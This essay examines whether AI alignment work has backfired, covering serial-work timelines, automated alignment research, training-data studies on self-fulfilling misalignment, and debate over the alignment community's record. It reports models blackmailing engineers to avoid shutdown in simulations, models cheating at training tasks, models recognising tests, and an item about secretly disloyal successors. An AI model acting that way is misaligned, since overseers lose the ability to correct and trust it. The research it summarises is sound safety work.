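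Soares objects that the trade can be bad even when the alignment gain is enormous. In his toy model, AGI is 26 years away. Making it safe takes 900 person-years of work that many people can do at once, plus 25 years of what he calls *serial* work, which more people can't speed up because each step has to wait for the one before. If someone finishes all the parallel work but brings AGI forward by 2 years, only 24 years remain, and the serial work can't be finished in time.

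The 900 person-years that made the project look generous weren't scarce, since a hundred researchers could have done that work in nine years while the serial work continued. It had been possible to make AGI safe, but the project made failure certain.

The numbers are chosen to make the point as clear as possible. In this model, losing two years changes the outcome only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI were 40 years away, there would still be plenty of time for the serial work, and if it were 20 years away, the serial work would fail with or without the project.

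Since nobody knows the date, the cost is better expressed as a probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 45 years from now:

chance of enough serial time without the project = 20 / 40 = 50 per cent

chance of enough serial time with the project = 18 / 40 = 45 per cent

If the parallel work is an independent requirement, the project breaks even if it raises the chance of finishing that work by a ninth, for example from 80 to 89 per cent. A large contribution to that work could then be worth two years, but only if others were unlikely to do it in time.

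Soares's argument therefore depends on the assumption that alignment needs years of serial work that nobody can speed up, and that this is the work that won't be finished in time. His evidence comes from the history of mathematics and physics, where some theories needed a person to rethink the basic concepts for years, and some fields advanced only after a new generation had grown up with flawed concepts and replaced those concepts. If alignment needs three such rounds, a rush of researchers in the last five years before AGI won't be enough. He classes observations of how existing models behave as more parallel, since many people could make them at the same time.

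One objection is that researchers will learn far more, and have more money and talent, once they have something close to AGI to study. Soares answers that this would mostly add parallel labour. He makes some allowance for theoretical research that might help capabilities, because it addresses the serial part of the work, but he wants researchers to avoid publishing large advances that would bring AGI closer.

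AI itself could weaken the assumption. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models AI systems that replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable ones, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. At that speed, 25 years of pure thought would take ten months. But *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) points out that experiments and training runs also have steps that must happen in order. If 5 of the 25 years consisted of waiting for experiments that nobody could speed up, the total would be:

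20 / 30 + 5 ≈ 5.7 years

Faster thinking would help capabilities researchers too, so the deadline would probably move closer at the same time.

### Automating alignment research

Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 as Sequent, wants to use AI to speed up alignment research. It lists chief scientist Geoffrey Irving's early work on RLHF and on DeepMind's first large language models among his qualifications. Ngo cites the same work as an example of alignment researchers speeding up AI.

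In August 2026, Resolution said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it would receive $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that once funded OpenAI.

Ngo worries that Resolution will produce a lot of capabilities progress, because building an automated alignment researcher is so similar to building an automated capabilities researcher. He published this after Resolution offered him a job and then withdrew the offer over concerns that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire others. That gives readers a reason for caution, but he had already raised his general concern about automating alignment research in a document he shared during the interviews. He admits that he didn't press Resolution on how it planned to avoid the problem.

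Resolution's description of its plan gives the worry some support. Resolution says that today's models lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and it hopes to improve their judgement by collecting data from human experts. An AI company would want the same judgement in a system that designs stronger models. Tools that catch a model's mistakes in long research projects would also be as useful to the company as to Resolution.

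Resolution defends its approach by arguing that alignment research is already falling behind. It thinks superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and AI companies have more money and test their ideas faster. It plans to combine experiments with mathematical theory, so that results are checked both ways before anyone relies on them. It has ruled out large training runs and will publish openly by default, "subject to dual-use review". It says it isn't confident that automation will work in time, and it wants to be independent enough to say so loudly if it finds only obstacles.

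The review could make a big difference, but Resolution has not explained in either announcement what it would hold back. A proof about how to supervise an AI through debate has fairly specific uses, but publishing a large collection of expert judgements about good research could help every AI company at once.

Compared with no action, Resolution probably has little effect on capabilities as long as it mostly writes tools around the companies' own models, because those companies already have strong reasons to automate research and far more money to do it. The effect could be much larger if Resolution found a way to teach research judgement that the companies had missed. Its benefit depends on the same discovery, because without better judgement the models would mainly speed up well-specified proofs and experiments, which researchers can already do in parallel. Resolution suggests that the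 hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, which is close to what Soares means by serial work.

The AI companies could also provide more serial time by slowing down. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that this would be hard, but that agreement among fewer than ten people would probably be enough.

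## Writing about dangerous AI that ends up in training data

Writing about the dangers of AI might do harm even if no human reads it, unlike an interpretability paper. Language models learn from web text that includes papers, essays and forum posts warning that AI systems will deceive their developers, resist shutdown and seize power. A company then tells the trained model that it is an AI assistant. If most of the AIs described in its training data betray people, the model may predict that an AI assistant would too, and act accordingly.

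Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. If it is common, people who warned about deceptive AI have made AI more deceptive, which would be pessimization judged by their own goal. Researchers can test for this by training a second model without the warnings as a control.

### Blackmail and science fiction

In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers after learning that it could be replaced (Euronews, 2026). Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that models from many developers misbehaved in similar scenarios, in one case blackmailing engineers to avoid shutdown. These were simulations with invented people, and Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

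In May 2026 Anthropic offered an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*, which also includes a technical account of its safety training by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company thinks the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is a hypothesis, and the website Silicon Canals published a correction on 3 October 2026 after presenting it as a proven cause. The explanation also covers decades of robot stories, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that safety researchers' writing did any of the damage.

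Silicon Canals adds that later Claude models may have read about the blackmail test during training. A model may behave well only because it recognizes a test, so published warnings can also make safety tests less informative.

An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 gives better evidence that documents can change how a model behaves. As *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes it, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat at their training tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. Ordinary safety training made the models behave well in chats, but they still misbehaved as agents. When the researchers used documents to break the association between cheating and being bad, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. What a model has read about cheating apparently affects what else it does once it cheats, though the experiment did not remove warnings about dangerous AI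 from the training data.

### Training with and without the text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing that. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed nearly everything about AI, about 9 per cent of the documents, and repeated some of the remaining documents to make up the difference. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. One model's artificial documents showed AIs behaving badly when they faced a difficult choice, and the other's showed them behaving well.

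The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Another AI model wrote the questions from safety literature, basing 2,671 on essays, blog posts and podcasts, and 1,503 on a textbook. The artificial documents covered only the situations in the 2,671 questions, so the textbook questions show whether the effect spreads to other situations.

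The researchers then gave all four models the same further training, first on about two million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The last column is for models told they are AI assistants.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
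| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 41 |
| AI text filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 | 12 |

Filtering out the AI text therefore reduced misaligned answers by 14 percentage points on the first set of questions and 18 on the second. After further training, the filtered model still gave fewer misaligned answers, by 4 to 13 points depending on the set of questions and the instructions.

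The results from adding documents support the hypothesis less clearly. Adding thousands of documents about badly behaved AIs for each article question raised the rate by only 6 points and had no effect on the textbook questions. After further training, the model given these documents gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary model, and removing text about AI also seemed to help. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

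Timing made a large difference for the documents about badly behaved AIs. The final rate was 48 per cent when those documents came only at the very end, just before the further training, and 27 per cent when they were spread throughout. For documents about well-behaved AIs, the corresponding rates were 14 and 12 per cent. A commenter on the draft of *Alignment Pretraining* had guessed that content mattered more than timing, which was roughly right for the well-behaved AIs. Safety writing is scattered through ordinary web text, so it is more like the documents that were spread throughout, unless a company happens to select a lot of it for the last stage.

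### How far to trust the fourteen points

Choosing at random would give 50 per cent misaligned answers, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent doesn't show much of a preference for treachery. It may simply have been bad at the test. The ordinary model was also the one most inclined to choose an answer by its position. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so an answer chosen by position is misaligned half the time. Suppose the ordinary model had the same real tendencies as the filtered one but chose by position in a fifth of its answers:

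0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 31 ≈ 35 per cent

That would account for 4 of the 14 points. A model that did this would choose the first answer about 60 per cent of the time, the upper end of the range for most of the prompts in the study. So position probably explains part of the gap, but not most of it.

Each model was also trained only once. The published margins of error, of 1 or 2 points, cover changes in the wording of the prompts but not differences between training runs. Such results can be fragile. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that harmless extra training on coding and multiple-choice questions returned some models to their old rates of misalignment. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated this with much more data, and they wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

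In another experiment, they found that none of the training texts protected the models against harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all four models on narrow sets of harmful advice, for example about medicine or risky investments. Every model then began to give bad answers on unrelated subjects, and none was consistently better than the others.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same artificial documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

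On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. On more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. The version trained on text about well-behaved AIs did better on a blackmail test, but the one trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In chats, both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models worked as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

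OpenAI has no firm explanation. It raises the possibility that training on any text about misalignment makes the problem more salient to the model, so that later training works better. If so, warnings about dangerous AI could make models slightly safer, which would also fit the odd 27 per cent figure in the earlier study.

This weakens the case for self-fulfilling misalignment in deployed systems, but it doesn't contradict the filtering result. All three of OpenAI's versions had already been trained on ordinary web text, including whatever it contains about hostile AI. If that text had caused most of the possible damage, a few hundred thousand more documents would add little. No published study appears to have repeated the filtering experiment, at any size.

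### Three baselines, three training runs

A model trained without safety writing would be a direct test of whether that writing made models worse. Each of the three baselines needs a different training run:

| Run | Safety writing | Fiction and journalism about hostile AI | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Out | In | Nothing |
| Random action | Out | In | Unrelated text of equal length |
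| Replacement | Out | In | More of the same fiction and journalism |
| Filtered model of Tice and colleagues | Out | Out | Repeated ordinary text |

In the no-action run, the safety writers wrote nothing. In the random-action run, they wrote the same amount about something else, such as gardening or tax law. Measuring how much the results vary by subject would take several of these runs, since each samples only one possible subject. In the replacement run, other people wrote the warnings. The training data includes the fiction and journalism that would exist anyway, with enough of it repeated to make up the missing length.

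None of the published experiments appears to match any of the first three rows. The filtered model combines parts of the first two, since its training data has unrelated text in place of the safety writing, but that data also lacks the novels, the news and the companies' own announcements. The filter removed any document containing a term such as "OpenAI", "transformer" or "HAL 9000", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The researchers accepted removing a lot of harmless text so that they would miss as little as possible. One discarded article reported on a public meeting about military ethics and mentioned a robot that looks for land mines.

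The 14 points are therefore the combined effect of all writing about AI. Safety writing's share depends on how large the effect would have been without it. Suppose that a model trained on the fiction and journalism but not the safety writing gave misaligned answers 43 per cent of the time (an invented figure). Safety writing would then have added only 2 points, bringing the rate to 45 per cent, because the other writing would have produced almost all of the effect by itself. A small contribution is plausible, since HAL and Skynet were famous long before most safety researchers had published anything.

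But safety writing may have more influence than its volume suggests. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction about good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than their artificial documents, many of which resembled short, dense articles about what an AI does in a particular situation. If bad examples work the same way, a page explaining how an AI would deceive its developers might affect a model more than a page of a novel. But the artificial documents also closely matched the test questions, which may be why they worked better.

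The missing runs would not be very expensive at this size, since Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000. Sorting the text would be harder. A strict no-action run should also leave out any newspaper report about a safety researcher's warning and any novel the warning inspired, since neither would exist without the warning. The researchers would also have to guess what the journalists and novelists would have written instead.

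### What the companies and the readers do

The no-action baseline should also include AI companies' responses, such as adding documents about well-behaved AIs to their training text. When Tice and colleagues added such documents to both ordinary and filtered text, the two resulting models scored similarly after further training. On the article questions, the model trained on ordinary text scored between 2 points better and 3 points worse than the other, depending on its instructions. The extra documents lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 points on average, so companies might choose not to add them. If they do, safety writing would do very little harm through training data, at least on tests like these.

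Safety writers also deserve some credit for the remedy. Each artificial document was based on a question from safety literature, and essays by people worried about AI had led the researchers to the hypothesis.

Later safety training may matter more than any of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, told to be helpful, harmless and honest, chose the misaligned answer less than 1 per cent of the time. The questions are easy for a strong model, so this shows only that it can identify the answer its developers want. Behaving well while acting alone for hours is much harder. Models with 6.9 billion parameters can't work alone for that long at all, so their rates describe only which action they pick from a list.

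Even a perfect no-action run would remove the warnings only from the model's training data. The people who trained and tested the model would still have read them. If a company hired a safety team because of the warnings, the model trained without them would still benefit from that team's work, so the comparison would leave out this benefit of the warnings. It would also miss any harm the warnings caused through people, such as by inspiring someone to start a lab. A training run could therefore show that safety writing made models worse through their training data without showing whether the writing did more good than harm.

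Harm through training data is also easier to prevent than harm through people, because a company can keep a text out of its models' training data while leaving it available to everyone else. Tice and colleagues think filtering out some material may be worthwhile, such as detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching. They think so even though adding good examples worked better overall. Writers can't make a company filter their work, but they could label it so that a company could remove it without also removing other texts, such as articles about land mines.

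## The AI alignment community as a whole

The alignment community produced several founders of AI labs, much of the team that developed RLHF, and many of the writers who warn about dangerous AI. In a series of essays in 2026, Ngo says that the community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities and has mostly done the reverse, while some of its members gained a lot of power. If the community is judged as a whole, its members can't excuse what they did by saying that another member would have done it anyway, only that an outsider would have.

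### Losing, making mistakes and being useful to others

*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* offers three ordinary explanations for a movement that seems to have produced the opposite of what it wanted. The movement may have lost and then been blamed by outsiders for a problem that got worse for other reasons. It may have made one big mistake in a field where a single mistake can wipe out years of good work. Or opportunists may have used its cause for their own ends.

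The critic thinks all three happened to AI safety. Some companies ignored the warnings. Many people heard that AI was a huge threat but only took in that it was huge. Some businessmen raised money by claiming to care about safety when they didn't.

Only the first explanation, that the movement simply lost, contradicts Ngo. If it is right, AI would be about as advanced without the movement, and the gap is near zero. But if a garbled warning drew investors into AI, or the movement helped opportunists raise money, the gap could be clearly negative. Either case would then be pessimization, however ordinary its cause, and Ngo would call it indirect pessimization. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether these cases have enough in common to justify a special term.

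The critic also complains that Ngo treats every mistake as avoidable. Suppose a group wants to stop an oil refinery on a wetland. It could ally with people who worry about carbon emissions, people who care about wildlife, lovers of the countryside, neighbours who dislike noise, and people who hate big companies. It doesn't know whether it needs two of these allies or all five. The lovers of the countryside may later fight its solar panels, but they may also be the only people numerous enough to save a moor from farmers. The group has to guess whom to invite, because only a flawless group would know.

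In his reply, Ngo said he had made the same complaint about two ideas popular among his colleagues, Scott Alexander's "Moloch" and Yudkowsky's "civilizational inadequacy". Moloch is Alexander's name for whatever makes people fail to cooperate, and Ngo thinks people who use it are comparing the real world with one of perfect coordination. He added that avoiding something is a poor guide to action. He said people whose main principle is not to pessimize will probably just accuse one another of it until everything collapses. He would rather they told each other to be virtuous.

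The critic then suggested that activists often work among adversaries, where a small slip does far more harm to their cause than it would elsewhere. Ngo said this was closer to his view, but that activism isn't special. He expects that law firms often undermine the respect for the law they profess, which surprises people less because they trust law firms less. The critic now reads the concept as a prediction that one remedy, something like virtue, works for most of these failures. Ngo accepts that it should count against the concept if he can't specify the mechanisms precisely.

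None of this settles whether the alignment community is an example of pessimization. It is also hard to stop comparing the community with a perfect one. In his series, Ngo praises the early rationalists, the online movement around Yudkowsky's writings, for their intellectual clarity. A commenter objected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had spent years planning to build a self-improving "friendly" AI itself, with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. Ngo answered that this plan would have failed gracefully, since its first step was to solve the theory. That is a fair defence of MIRI, but the commenter was right that the realistic alternative to what the community did would also have involved mistakes.

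### Who would have taken their place

The critic's boldest claim is that the AI safety community has performed "well above replacement". The critic argues that without this community, optimistic futurists would have filled the same role and hardly noticed the dangers until it was too late.

The part about noticing is plausible. A sceptical comment on *The AI people have been right a lot* points out that films had already made dangerous AI familiar, with *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999. But that familiarity wasn't enough to get many people working on the problem. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers and gives a guess of at least 100,000 AI researchers.

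It is harder to say whether the optimists would have drawn the same money and attention to AI. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) describes how the community's networks helped the labs. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the institute that became MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the movement, also invested early in DeepMind. From 2015 to 2022 the movement's leaders openly backed a recruiting pipeline to the AI labs, whose heads spoke and recruited at effective altruist conferences.

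Optimists could have done some of this. They would also have held conferences, and investors can seek profits from AI without believing it is dangerous. But optimists would not have had Musk's reason for starting a rival to Google, or the reason Anthropic's founders had for leaving OpenAI. They would therefore probably have produced less alignment research and a slower race.

Ngo's own remarks suggest the same. He thinks people who reason clearly enough to take alignment seriously can produce orders of magnitude more capabilities progress than equally clever mainstream researchers. If so, a community of optimists would have progressed much more slowly. But he rejects the journalist Karen Hao's view that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because she ignores how quickly computing gets cheaper. A commenter on *What just happened?* likewise expects that Google, Facebook,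 the chip company Nvidia and university researchers would eventually have built them. The commenter adds that no heads of AI labs would have been on record about the danger by then.

A simple model shows how much slower the optimists would have had to be. Suppose that what matters is the amount of useful alignment work done before powerful AI arrives:

preparation = useful work per year × years until powerful AI

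Suppose also, with invented numbers, that powerful AI arrives 30 years after the community formed. If the community quadrupled the rate of useful work, the world would have been better prepared without it only if AI would otherwise have taken more than 120 years to arrive. If the community raised the rate by only a fifth, that threshold falls to 36 years, so the community would be a net harm if it made AI arrive more than six years sooner.

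The critic's verdict therefore depends at least as much on how useful the alignment research was as on how much the community sped up AI. (The model also ignores Soares's point about serial work, which would make lost years cost more.)

### What the ratio would have been

A commenter on Ngo's series said it is easy to show that alignment research accelerated capabilities, but asked what the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research.

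Some invented figures show why this matters. Each column has its own arbitrary unit.

| | Alignment progress | Capabilities progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the community | 2 | 80 | 1 to 40 |
| With the community | 10 | 100 | 1 to 10 |

In this example the community sped up capabilities considerably. But it multiplied alignment progress by 5 and capabilities progress by only 1.25, so it did what it had planned. These multipliers can be compared even if the two kinds of progress are measured in units that can't be. Even a long, accurate list of the community's contributions to capabilities covers only part of the table, and Ngo would also need the first row and the alignment column.

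The ratio can make the community look more successful than it is, though. If alignment progress would otherwise have been close to zero, almost any research looks like a huge improvement. Going from 0.1 to 1 is a tenfold increase, but it may be worthless if a safe outcome requires 50.

No one knows how to fill in the alignment column either. Ngo thinks there has been little meaningful progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, and that another, David Dalrymple, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The article itself is less optimistic. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares alignment with steam engine safety, using an AI model's estimate of how much work it took to make steam engines safe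 between about 1700 and 1900. This is an ingenious way to measure effort, but it can't show how much of the effort on AI has succeeded.

One participant in the discussion of *What just happened?* argued that companies will fix visible problems anyway, so safety researchers who fix them early add little. Another replied that a company can't sell a model that badly misbehaves, so better alignment also brings the next model sooner. If both are right, research on today's visible problems does less for alignment than it seems to, and more for capabilities.

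In the same discussion, the commenters Lukas and Tom found that they were judging the community against different baselines. Lukas said that "pessimized" naturally means worse than if the people had done nothing. By that test he thought the community had succeeded, because without the community, alignment would be less advanced at today's level of capabilities. Tom agreed it was implausible that the community as a whole had done worse than nothing, but he thought it had plausibly done worse than it could have with nearby, obvious strategies, such as refusing to do capabilities work.

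Lukas objected only to the word "pessimizing", not to the complaint itself. By the same standard, he said, one could accuse effective altruists of pessimizing animal welfare because some of them work on the long-term future instead. He is right about the word. Tom's comparison is fairer than the ideal baseline because it includes only options that people knew they had, but it too measures only how much more they could have gained.

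### Starting a race and stopping one

Another commenter thought there might have been no mistake to explain. In their view, capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If no feasible strategy would have produced a much better ratio, the poor ratio isn't evidence that anyone chose badly.

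The first half explains why alignment lagged, but not why people who cared about it worked on capabilities, since someone who finds alignment too hard can do something else. The second half is more persuasive, because warning people that AI will be immensely powerful also advertises it. Staying silent would have avoided this but attracted fewer alignment researchers.

People foresaw this problem. In 2013, Landau-Taylor asked two leading rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, why their awareness campaign would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible that they would make things worse, but that neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is his own recollection, and he believes events proved him right. He also admits that they all imagined a contest with foreign projects,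 like the Space Race, rather than American companies competing for profit.

He expects the same with governments. If activists persuade the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future, he thinks it will fund and organize the research for military purposes. Like Ngo, he judges the movement by its goal rather than his own. He sees no reason to expect AGI soon, and says that if he did, he would want it to arrive before American institutions decline further.

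Ngo also thinks the community is making a mistake by trying to get the US government to take AGI more seriously. An August 2026 response to him argues that this isn't a mistake, because government may be one of the few ways to restrain companies that won't listen to anyone else.

The same response considers a summary of Ngo's view, that people do the wrong thing because they underestimate their own power. It argues that before accepting this, one has to rule out that they really were too few. If winning a dispute inside a lab takes half the staff and only 5 per cent agree with you, it makes sense to recruit more people. If close to half already agree, you could organize a pledge that binds nobody until enough people have signed.

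One such pledge commits its signatories to march in Washington against superintelligence once 100,000 people have signed. It had 1,105 signatures on 19 June 2026 and 1,221 on 11 August. At that rate it would take more than 120 years to reach its target. Sign-ups could speed up, and a public march is a poor guide to what researchers inside a lab could achieve, but the slow growth is evidence against the idea that the movement is stronger than it realizes.

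One convinced billionaire is enough to found an AI lab, but a pause requires nearly everyone capable of building the technology to agree. A small group like the alignment community may therefore have had a large effect on the speed of AI while having very little power to slow it down. Ngo could blame its members for starting labs, but it would be less fair to blame them for failing to close those labs.

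### Inferring a tendency

Ngo leaves open whether faster AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't think he can reason reliably about consequences on that scale. His case against trusting the community with power therefore depends on showing that it tends to produce the opposite of its stated goals.

A tendency to pessimize is a series of outcomes that are each worse than a baseline, so every outcome needs a baseline. Ngo doesn't need to know how much worse each outcome was. If the goal is not to speed up AI, the outcome is worse than the baseline whether ChatGPT sped up AI by one week or sixteen. But the goal he attributes to the community is to advance alignment faster than capabilities, so whether an outcome was worse also depends on how much alignment progress each project produced.

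Uncertain signs don't add up as neatly as a list of them suggests. Suppose a critic examines five projects and concludes that each probably backfired, with 60 per cent confidence. The critic's list will show five backfires out of five. If the five judgements are independent, though, the likeliest true number is three, and the chance that at least four really backfired is:

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 34 per cent

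In this case they aren't even independent. The verdicts on OpenAI, Anthropic and RLHF all depend partly on what Google would have done without them, so a critic who is wrong about Google could be wrong about all three. (Picking the projects because they seem to have backfired would weaken the inference further.)

Sam Marks pressed Ngo on this. Marks leads a team at Anthropic that works on scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check. He agreed that he was following much the same policy as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, and that he should stop if that policy had made things worse. But he wanted the benefits counted too. He wrote that today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and that they write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor.

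Ngo replied that many things had indeed gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. The careful accounting Marks wanted would depend on counterfactuals that Ngo doesn't think anyone can evaluate reliably. That answer undermines his own charge that alignment researchers tend to produce the opposite of their goals, because the charge also depends on knowing what would have happened without them.

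Ngo has a better argument that doesn't depend on outcomes. He says the community has produced a discrediting number of rationalizations. One of his examples is Christiano's retrospective on RLHF, whose original version, according to Ngo, didn't mention ChatGPT. People whose arguments always favour what they already wanted to do are unreliable whether or not their projects turn out well. Showing this requires only a record of what they argued and when, not a baseline. But this argument only establishes that their reasoning was bad, and their projects can still do good.

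He would go further and have the community treat any appeal to hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalization, unless the person making it has already shown a lot of integrity. Lukas preferred that people do their honest best with such questions, because he thought the rule would demand too much conformity and exclude good strategies. The rule would also apply to Ngo's main accusation, that the community pessimized its goal, because that is a claim about a hard-to-evaluate counterfactual.

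Two corrections show how easily individual cases in the record can change. A commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky had praised OpenAI's RLHF research at the time. Someone else clarified that Yudkowsky was praising a follow-up paper on summarizing text, because its authors had realized that the method would break down under too much pressure and then measured when it did. Ngo found this surprising, and moved a little towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. He also withdrew a claim that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size. These corrections are to his credit, but many more like them would undermine a tendency inferred from a handful of cases.

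Ngo proposes that people state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say so when events disprove those beliefs or they change their minds. This would produce firmer evidence. If a founder promises not to push the frontier and then does, anyone can see the broken promise without guessing what Google would have done. A broken promise isn't pessimization, but Ngo wants to know whom to trust with power, and a record of kept and broken promises is more useful for that than a disputed list of backfires.

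### What the accusation costs

*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* predicts that the word will do harm if it catches on. People who did nothing would tell those who tried something difficult and failed that they had made matters worse. Accusers would stop asking why an effort failed, because "pessimization" sounds like an explanation. The people most discouraged from trying would be those who read a lot, including some who would have done better than whoever took their place. Ngo agreed that the concept could demoralize people.

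The no-action baseline makes this likely. Anyone who does nothing has a gap of zero by definition. Suppose that a type of project has an even chance of gaining the world 10 months or losing it 4. On average it gains 3 months, so a hundred such projects should gain about 300. But around fifty of them will have pessimized, and if people talk only about negative gaps, someone who never started a project will have the best record. Counting the positive gaps as well would correct this. The ideal baseline would also correct it, because someone who could have done a lot of good and did nothing looks very bad by that standard.

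This danger has come up in practice. Ngo told Lukas that alignment researchers should find an alternative to their current strategy or "go sit on a beach somewhere". Lukas thought their work clearly did more good than harm, in which case stopping it would be a net loss.

In practice, however, people who hold back research get little praise for it. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, recalled that in early 2023 the group discussed giving language models space to work through problems, as people do with pen and paper. They saw this would make the models more capable, so they published nothing and went back to theory. Afterwards, he wrote, the group struggled to keep its people and find funding. It might have become bigger and more famous if it had pursued the idea.

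Ngo expects communities that give credit for such restraint to achieve more in the long run. But anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea. One commenter suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each idea and revealing the idea once others had found it. Someone who had considered doing this replied that showing that an idea was good would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, which is too much work for something you have decided not to do.

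People who state their goals are also the most exposed to the accusation. Ngo criticizes alignment researchers because he thinks they take their effect on the world more seriously than any other community of similar size, and so might learn from their mistakes. An AI company that never claimed to care about safety can't pessimize that goal, however reckless it is. If the label became common, groups could avoid it most easily by making no promises.
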